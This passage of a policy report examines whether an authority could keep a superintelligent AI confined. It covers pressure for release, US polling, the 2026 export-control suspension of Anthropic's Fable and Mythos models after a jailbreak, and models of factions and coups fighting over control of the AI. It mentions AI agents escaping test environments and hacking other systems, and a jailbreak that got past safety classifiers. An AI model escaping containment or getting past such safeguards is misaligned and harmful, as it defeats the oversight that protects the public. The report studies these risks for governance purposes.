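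Some people would want the system released because they want AI to take humanity's place. In an early description of this view, *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis used the name "Cosmists" for people who think that building godlike machines is humanity's highest purpose, even if the machines might wipe humans out. He called their opponents "Terrans" and predicted a war between the two that would kill billions. There are probably few Cosmists, and they would lose any vote. But most of the wartime atomic spies acted out of belief, and a single Cosmist on the staff might do the same and release the system.

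### Why the pressure builds

| Group | What it gains from release | What might satisfy it while the AI stays confined |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Automation at machine speed | Licences for the AI's inventions, and access equal to their competitors' |
| Armed forces | Faster decisions than a rival's | AI-designed defences, or a treaty that binds the rival |
| Patients and their families | Cures sooner | Priority for medical questions and quicker trials |
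| People who think confinement wrongs the AI | An end to its captivity | Possibly better treatment or an independent check on whether it can suffer |
| Attached users | A companion nobody can withdraw | Guaranteed access |
| Supporters of AI succession | A world run by greater minds | Nothing |

The groups that gain from release can mostly say what they would gain and when, while the risk falls on everyone and stays invisible until something goes wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that release would earn one company $50 billion a year and add a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills everybody. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, so release would more than double that person's risk. Across eight billion people, the added risk amounts to an average of eight million deaths a year. The company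 could show its shareholders the profits every quarter, but nobody could point to a victim until the disaster came. The shareholders would be in danger too, but each would bear only one eight-billionth of the harm.

Every useful answer from the AI adds to the pressure to release it, partly because the answer looks like evidence that the AI is safe. This could persuade people who are unmoved by the other reasons for release, including the scientists who work with the system every day.

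A confined AI's good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose officials start with a 20% estimate that the AI would be dangerous if released, and that a dangerous AI would give one visibly bad answer in every 10,000 while a safe AI would give none. After 1,000 good answers, their estimate should fall only to 18%. If a dangerous AI would behave perfectly for as long as it was confined, the estimate should stay at 20% however many good answers it gave. Few politicians would find this argument persuasive if the AI had just produced a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

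Direct safety tests would help, but they probably wouldn't settle the matter. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any given test 80% of the time. He says such tests are good at identifying clearly terrible systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### An open box that nobody voted for

Nearly everything in the last column of the table above means more users, more questions or more speed. An authority that tried to placate each group in turn could end up releasing the system without ever deciding to. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the launch may be a series of small advances and deployments rather than a single moment.

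Review of the system's answers would probably weaken first. Suppose the authority starts with 100 scientists who each ask ten questions a day, and an expert spends ten minutes checking each answer. That would take about 21 full-time reviewers, and 100,000 users would take about 21,000, all of them qualified to judge the work of a superintelligence. Long before the system had that many users, somebody would suggest checking one answer in ten, and later one in a thousand.

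The AI would then be given tools. At first it might design an experiment that a technician sets up by hand. Later it might fill in the order for the laboratory's robots, which the technician approves by pressing a button. After a year without mistakes, one press might approve a hundred orders. Sotala gives the military example of robots that point out hidden snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to shoot wherever the robot points, their approval is already a formality, and arming the robot only removes it.

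Even a careful review board can miss risk that builds up in small steps. A board that rejects any step with more than a 2% risk would approve ten steps of 1% each, which together carry a risk of almost 10%. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an American project, every request for new tools or data would go to the board. That is a good start, but the board would also need an overall limit covering how many people use the AI, what it can control and how many of its answers go unchecked. Permissions could also expire every year. People who wanted wide access would then have to win approval again each time, and access would gradually shrink if nobody acted.

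### What does the public want?

All of these groups face a large majority of American adults who want AI to slow down. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development, and 64% said it was "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

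Other pollsters offered different choices and got similar results. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, also let people answer that they were not sure. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described a Fox News poll that asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China. Gallup asked them to choose between safety rules and speed. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* also gives the results.

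| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, or too slowly | 64% to 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, or too slowly | 63% to 2% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first | 80% to 9% |
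| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |

The last row shows that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence completely. When voters could choose safety standards instead, only about a fifth chose a ban. Many people seem willing to support whichever cautious policy a pollster describes.

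Most of this support is also conditional. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* puts the share who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI at 30%. An official announcement that the boxed AI had passed its safety tests could therefore persuade much of the majority for restraint to support release, making release the majority view.

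None of these pollsters asked whether to keep a superintelligence confined after it had started curing diseases. People who want AI to slow down today have not yet experienced the benefits they would be giving up, and they might answer differently if the system could help a sick relative.

### What would make the majority count?

So far this majority has had little influence on the White House. Trump opposes a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. Disapproval is not much of a threat when voters see no better alternative. On AI, 23% trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a survey in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. But respondents did not have to weigh that position against the candidate's views on taxes or abortion, as they would in an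 election.

The majority opposed to release would do better with an organised group at its core that stands to lose something specific, and workers are the obvious candidates. About as many Americans want the government to protect jobs from AI as want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks on his own route can oppose release without having a view on catastrophic risk. This alliance has limits, because a confined AI could also design self-driving trucks, and its members might accept a generous pension in exchange for their votes.

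Rules could partly make up for voters' inattention, since most voters will be inattentive most of the time. If permissions expired, access would lapse unless someone renewed it. The authority could publish its user numbers, the tools it had connected and the share of answers it checked, so that journalists and opposition parties could see access widening. Past a fixed total, further access could require a vote in parliament or a referendum, so that somebody would at least have to defend the decision to continue a gradual release.

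A public vote alone would be a risky safeguard because the majority's position is so conditional. The statement that Transformer covered, whose signatories range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, would ban superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support. If the same two conditions applied to release, neither the public nor the experts could secure it without the other's support. This test would work best if many of the scientists judging the AI's safety had never used it, since its regular users would gain the most from its release.

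These polls are all American. An authority that shared control with China, or with eight allies, would need the other governments to follow the same rules, and some of those governments answer to publics with different views or are not accountable to voters.

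## What happened when the most capable models were held back in 2026?

Few of the people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down have had to give up an AI they were using. Some people had to in June 2026, when the US government restricted two new models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, three days after their launch, and both went offline for everyone. This is the closest real case so far of an authority withholding a powerful AI from people who wanted it, although the models were commercial products used over the internet and nothing like a confined superintelligence.

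### Held back by choice for nine weeks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies, so they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws, and then to about 40 more. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

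The early results led foreign governments and companies to ask for access to the model. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to another 150 organisations, reportedly including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The number of organisations with access had grown from 12 to about 200 in eight weeks.

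This growth worried some officials. The administration had approved 111 new organisations, and Anthropic later told it of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next launch.

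Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which announced the new members, said the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a wider release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out the same day and are the same underlying model. Fable has "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards team in the month before the launch, and the US government and Britain's AISI had helped test the result, so the safeguards may have improved that fast. But Anthropic alone decided to launch, and it had a strong commercial reason to think the safeguards were good enough.

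### Off within a day

Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a ban. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

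The two sides give different accounts of Friday's events. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and imposed controls only as a last resort. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The source also said the government had known about the launch in advance and hadn't objected.

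The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

The jailbreak itself was probably minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But when it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, she also thought the government had overreacted, because the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask.

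One official gave Axios a broader reason for the order. No other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, the official said, and any model that did would have to go through the administration first. If that was the main concern, it didn't matter much how serious the jailbreak was.

### A private letter and a borrowed law

No American law gives the government a general power to withdraw a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action against Anthropic the first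 known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that could end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why neither fits the order well. The second ground concerns a few countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't have it.

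The government's best argument is probably distillation, which means using a model's answers to reproduce much of its ability. If a rival can do this, giving foreigners access to the model is a little like giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument doubtful, citing the rules on ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the US doesn't count as an export. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

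The order had little formal process behind it, and little law. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own risk assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of both parties criticised his agency's approach. A Democrat objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies, while a Republican questioned paying for more enforcement before examining the policies behind it.

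Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an American project, a supermajority of an expert board would have to approve a release. In June, one department imposed the restriction and later removed it. The department could therefore act within a day, but a company only had to satisfy that department to get its models back.

### Who wanted the models back?

Almost everyone wanted the models back in release, including the people who had restricted them. According to Business Recorder, Sacks wrote that weekend that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could go "back into general release". No organised group seems to have argued for keeping the models offline. Even the NSA, which had pressed for controls, was using a Mythos model.

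Anthropic pushed hardest. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and was losing time to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone to officials, and by Sunday senior technical staff had arrived in Washington. The talks ended without a deal on Tuesday 16 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new models across the industry. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe launches, but through a clear process set out in law.

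Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals would ignore export rules, so the order would only hold America back. The same objection could be made to almost any restriction on a model that others can match, but it would be weaker against an authority that had the only superintelligence.

America's allies had little say. The order treated Britons and Canadians the same as Russians, although Britain and Canada would be founding members of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes how losing the models weakened allies' cyber defences. When the government began to restore access, it started with American organisations.

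### The government's own users

The government was also a customer, but it was divided. In February the Pentagon had moved to cut off Anthropic, which wouldn't let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk", but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos Preview anyway. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency responsible for cybersecurity, wasn't on the list of organisations with access.

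The June order then cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an account that these included the agency's "red teams", which attack its own classified networks to find weaknesses. They had been allowed to use the model through Glasswing. Other NSA staff may have kept access to an earlier version under a separate arrangement, and Breaking Defense (2026) also reported that the preview version was probably unaffected.

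The order was meant to protect national security, but it took a defensive tool away from some of the people responsible for it. An authority that tightened access to a confined AI would probably face the same problem, and some of the strongest complaints would come from its own security services, often with good reason.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick granted the first exemption on 26 June, after 14 days. It let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, including government agencies and many of the country's largest companies, but Fable stayed offline. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic.

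The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the government had requested the limit without issuing a formal order. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. The company had good reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

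Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company made four promises as well:

- For models that advance the frontier in ways that matter to national security, it would give the government early access so that officials could test both the model and its safeguards.
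- It would investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

None of this gives the government a veto. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June also relies on cooperation, inviting developers to share new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal". The system is therefore largely compulsory in practice, at least while companies believe that the government would use export controls again and that the courts would allow it.

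### What remains restricted in December?

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 12 companies, and soon about 50 organisations | Not yet launched |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations | Not yet launched |
| 9 June | A small vetted group, for the new Mythos 5 | The public |
| 12 June | No customers, for Mythos 5; some users probably kept the preview version | Nobody |
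| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved American organisations, with others to follow | The public |
| December | Organisations that pass one of two vetting programmes | The public |

Anthropic has widened access to Mythos since July while continuing to vet its users. Over the summer it began building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products and let business customers scan their own code with the model, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it created three levels of access for security professionals, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), and moved the original Glasswing members into one of them.

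Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the rules for access to Mythos 5.2, the newest restricted model. Security teams apply through one programme and life scientists through another, because the model's knowledge of biology could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Approved customers pay by the amount of text they process, as they would for an ordinary model.

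The public uses the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, so Anthropic is withholding certain uses of it. The restriction depends on classifiers that the company says nobody can make perfect, and it is a much weaker barrier than confinement.

A developer also has to update its restrictions as its other models improve. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.1, the company's restricted model in September, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't in the Mythos class, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 was available by early October, so an ordinary model had overtaken the restricted one on this test within about a month, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

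Foreign oversight has meanwhile shrunk. Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Three months earlier, the company had cited AISI's tests in defence of Fable. If America's allies can't test a model, they have to trust what the company and the American government tell them about it.

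### Did anyone steal a model?

Outsiders used a restricted model in 2026, though there is no public evidence that anyone stole the weights of one. A handful of people in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They were still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the breach, though apparently not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating.

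The group never had a copy and Anthropic could cut it off, so this wasn't a leak by this report's definition. It was still serious, because the controls failed on the first day. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, so a breach was bound to happen. Even if each person had only a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with 100 people and 86% with 2,000.

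Lindner also thought that if a chat group could get in, China must already have done so. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also said they had overstated the risk and broken its rules for outside testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

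In the other incident, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The accusation, even if true, concerns executives' conversations rather than the theft of a model, though those conversations could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government.

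These cases suggest that weights have so far been easier to protect than access. But the public record probably makes weights look safer than they are, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would try to hide the theft, while a chat group has little reason to stay quiet. The US learned about some of its wartime atomic spies only years later.

### The European response

Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that some of their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

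The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August. It can examine them, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could put the tests beyond the Commission's reach. The same exemption might cover a boxed AI that its owner never put on the market, which would leave Europe with less power over the most dangerous system than over an ordinary chatbot.

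### How much do eighteen days tell us?

The American government had an easier task in June than an authority guarding a superintelligence would. It was dealing with one company subject to American law, and open-weight rivals were months behind. Customers could also use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while they waited. Even so, the first organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

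However, the government never meant to keep the models offline permanently. It had a specific complaint, which Anthropic dealt with, and officials had said from the first weekend that they wanted Fable back. Because the 18 days were spent settling a limited dispute, they are little evidence of how long a government could resist pressure to release a system it was determined to keep confined.

The vetting of Mythos users is better evidence that a restriction can last. It has continued for eight months and through several new versions, even though the company has a strong interest in selling to more people. One likely reason is that the public can use Fable, and many organisations that want more can apply for Mythos. Supplying most of what people want seems to reduce the pressure to release the rest, although the number of approved users has kept growing.

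Neither episode tested whether an AI could be confined, because Mythos and Fable worked for customers over the internet every day and the danger was that people would misuse them. The restrictions were also easy to lift and reimpose. Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after the order arrived, so officials could let Fable return knowing that they could withdraw it again the same evening. A government probably couldn't withdraw a superintelligence after releasing it, which is a reason to expect more caution. But its citizens would have no substitute like Opus 4.8 in the meantime, so the pressure to release the system would be much greater.

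## Would the authority itself hold together?

In June 2026, one part of the American government cut off an AI model that another part was using to test its own networks. A confined superintelligence would give its keepers far more to fight over than that hacking tool did, because whoever controlled access could ask it how to defeat the others.

A minister could ask the AI how to bring down the prime minister, and a general could ask it which officers would join a coup. The AI could stay confined throughout, since people would carry out the plan. Even a faction that didn't want sole control would have to worry that another would ask first. Tegmark's tests for a lasting system of control include whether it can survive collusion and takeovers from within. Political scientists have long studied the same problem without AI, and their models describe fairly precisely when allies turn on each other.

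### Why nobody could trust a promise to share

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational enemies ever fight, since fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. He imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't build trust, because whoever is betrayed dies and cannot retaliate.

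Courts, police and an army that obeys lawful orders normally protect factions inside a government from one another. A boxed AI could weaken that protection by telling one faction how to win over the army or discredit the judges. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that coups, civil wars and wars between states can all arise because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot commit itself to being generous later.

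Suppose generals and ministers share control of the AI equally and would be equally likely to win a fight over it. A fight would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. The ministers are about to get a new kind of access that will raise their chance of winning to 80%.

If the generals fight now, they can expect half of the 80% that survives, or 40% of the original total. If they wait, the ministers could expect 64% from a fight and will not settle for less, which leaves the generals with at most 36%. So the generals do better by fighting now, even though both sides would prefer a permanent equal split. The ministers can promise that split today, but they will have no reason to honour it once they are stronger.

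In Powell's model, if both sides care enough about the future, they fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the expected shift in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of the total that a fight destroys.

| Share that a fight would destroy | Shift in the chance of winning that leads to a fight |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than about 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
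| 40% | More than about 67 points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

A nuclear war belongs in the bottom row, but a coup inside the authority might belong in the top row if it only required changing the access codes and arresting a few people. Factions could therefore fight over a shift in power that two nuclear states would tolerate.

The same threshold applies to striking first, where Δ is the difference between a faction's chance of winning if it moves first and its chance if its opponent does. Fearon doubts that this motive alone has caused many wars. In July 1914 European leaders put great weight on attacking first, but they did not conclude that somebody would always want to attack, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks fear of decline is a more common cause. The declining side need not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will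 have to accept later.

For most officials, that peace means a comfortable retirement, and most lose power without fighting. The model applies better to cases in which the losers expect never to get another chance. Exclusive control of a superintelligence could easily create such a case.

Secrecy would make agreement harder still. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing the plan that gave it a chance of winning. A faction that had obtained a winning plan from the AI would be in the same position. Its opponents might reject a compromise they would have accepted if they had known about the plan.

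*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both parts of Fearon's theory to states approaching superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. Factions in one building would have less warning of an attack than states do, though they would also share laws and colleagues.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let other states gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it. Factions sharing an AI could similarly give everyone access to each answer at the same time. Powell adds that bargaining is more likely to fail when power shifts suddenly than when it shifts gradually. If so, the arrival of a much stronger version of the AI would be dangerous, especially if one faction could use it a month before the rest.

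### Why three factions may be safer than two

The commitment problem can also hold a group together, because members who plot to expel others have to trust their fellow plotters not to expel them next. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies ruling groups whose members can expel one another and cannot make binding promises. In its model, a coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be safe from further expulsions.

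Take three factions with powers of 3, 4 and 5, and suppose that any group with more than half the total power can expel the others. The total is 12, so any two factions can expel the third:

| Plotters | Their combined power | What happens after they expel the third faction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 of 12 | 4 has more than half of 7 and expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 of 12 | 5 has more than half of 8 and expels 3 |
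| 4 and 5 | 9 of 12 | 5 has more than half of 9 and expels 4 |

In a three-member council where no member can act alone, two would have to join forces to remove the third. The weaker of those two can see that the stronger would remove them next and refuses to take part, so all three stay. A two-member council would be safe only if its members had exactly equal power, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

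Adding members does not always make a council more stable. If a fourth faction with a power of 6 joins, the total rises to 18, and the original three, with a combined 12, can expel the newcomer even though it is the strongest faction. The three would be safe afterwards for the reasons in the table. When members have nearly equal power, the next stable size after three is seven, because a council of four, five or six always contains a group of three that can expel the rest and then stay together.

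A supermajority rule can also backfire. Suppose that expelling a member takes more than two thirds of the power. Factions 4 and 5 have 75% between them, so they can still expel faction 3. But afterwards 5 has only 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel 4. Neither can then expel the other, which removes the reason not to plot. A rule that makes a mistaken release less likely could therefore make a purge more attractive, if the same rule governed both releases and expulsions.

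These results depend on every faction knowing exactly how strong the others are, and the AI could change those strengths quickly. If faction 5 used the AI to raise its power above 7, it would have more than half the total and could expel the other two at once. The model also assumes that an expelled faction can do no harm, which is doubtful if its members know how to copy the AI.

A member that already has more than half the power needs no partners. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the US would hold 52% of the equity, have half the computers on its territory and have the strongest army. Six of the nine founders must agree to major decisions, but this rule would restrain the US only as long as it complied or the other founders held keys or switches that the project needed. If the US could ignore the rule and keep the machines running, it would be a dictator in the coalition model, and the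 other eight founders could only advise it.

### Guards who could take the system

The authority needs armed guards, and guards strong enough to protect the AI are also strong enough to seize it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) examines the same problem in armies, which can overthrow the governments they protect. Between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships.

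McMahon and Slantchev think a serious outside threat can keep a general loyal, because after overthrowing the ruler he would still have to defeat the enemy to enjoy his new position. They reject the usual view that such a threat makes a coup more likely by forcing the ruler to build a strong army.

In their model, let S be the strength of the general's forces, T the strength of the outside threat and 1 the strength of the ruler's own defences. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the general's forces defeat the threat with probability S/(S + T). Sole rule is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

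T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose S is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. A coup would succeed 80% of the time, and the general stays loyal once the outside threat reaches 8:

| Strength of the outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of attempting a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In this model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always prevent a coup, though sometimes only by leaving the army too weak for its job. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she expects a small threat, she ends up with a loyal army that would probably lose to a large one. If she wrongly expects a large threat, she arms a general who then has a strong reason to overthrow her. Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. McMahon and Slantchev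 cite two studies that found coups were less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis.

An authority with a boxed AI would have trouble on both counts. If it stopped every rival project, it would also remove the outside threat that helped keep its guards loyal. Anyone who could question the AI would probably know more about the remaining threats than the politicians, unless the politicians saw the same answers. The AI might even make the outside threat irrelevant. If the general in the example were sure of defeating any enemy, a coup would be worth 0.7 to him and loyalty only 0.5.

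In the model, there are two ways to keep the general loyal. Raising the value of his position from 0.5 to 0.7 works whatever the threat, so guards should be people who do very well under the existing arrangement. Cutting the strength of his forces from 4 to 1.5 also works, but lowers the chance of defeating a threat of 8 from 33% to 16%. McMahon and Slantchev advise rulers to choose the most competent officers available and limit their resources, rather than choose incompetent ones in the hope of loyalty.

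An authority would do better to limit its guards' strength from the start than to weaken them later, because they may act against it before the change takes effect. Milton Obote, the ruler of Uganda, came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him, but Amin overthrew him in 1971.

### What happens after an election?

An election can put new people in control of the AI while the guards and machines stay the same. The new officials decide which questions to ask it, and they may not share the beliefs that led their predecessors to confine it. Powell cites one Congress's inability to bind another as an example of why political promises fail. Likewise, a later parliament can repeal a law against release.

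Losing parties usually hand over power peacefully because they expect to compete again. That expectation weakens if the winners can ask a superintelligence how to win every future election. In the US, the outgoing president would have about eleven weeks to act between the vote and the inauguration. Everyone would know when power would shift and roughly how far. These conditions are close to the ones that lead to a preventive attack in Powell's model.

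Even without staging a coup, the outgoing government could use its last weeks to ask the AI for a political strategy, or it could keep a copy of the system. It could also add procedures to the project that its successors would find hard to remove. Powell cites research on politicians who deliberately make a policy less efficient to protect it from the next government. Such procedures might even be useful here, since a reckless president would take longer to release the AI if doing so required years of paperwork instead of a signature.

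Dictatorships avoid elections but have a worse problem with succession. The leader may die at any time, and the heir may be in dispute. Whoever has the AI's access codes when the leader dies would have a large advantage, so rivals would start competing for the codes years earlier.

The longer the authority lasts, the more likely it also is to have a bad leader at some point. Forethought uses an illustrative guess of 20% for the chance that a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses. If that chance were the same for each new leader and independent of who came before, there would be a 67% chance of at least one such leader among five.

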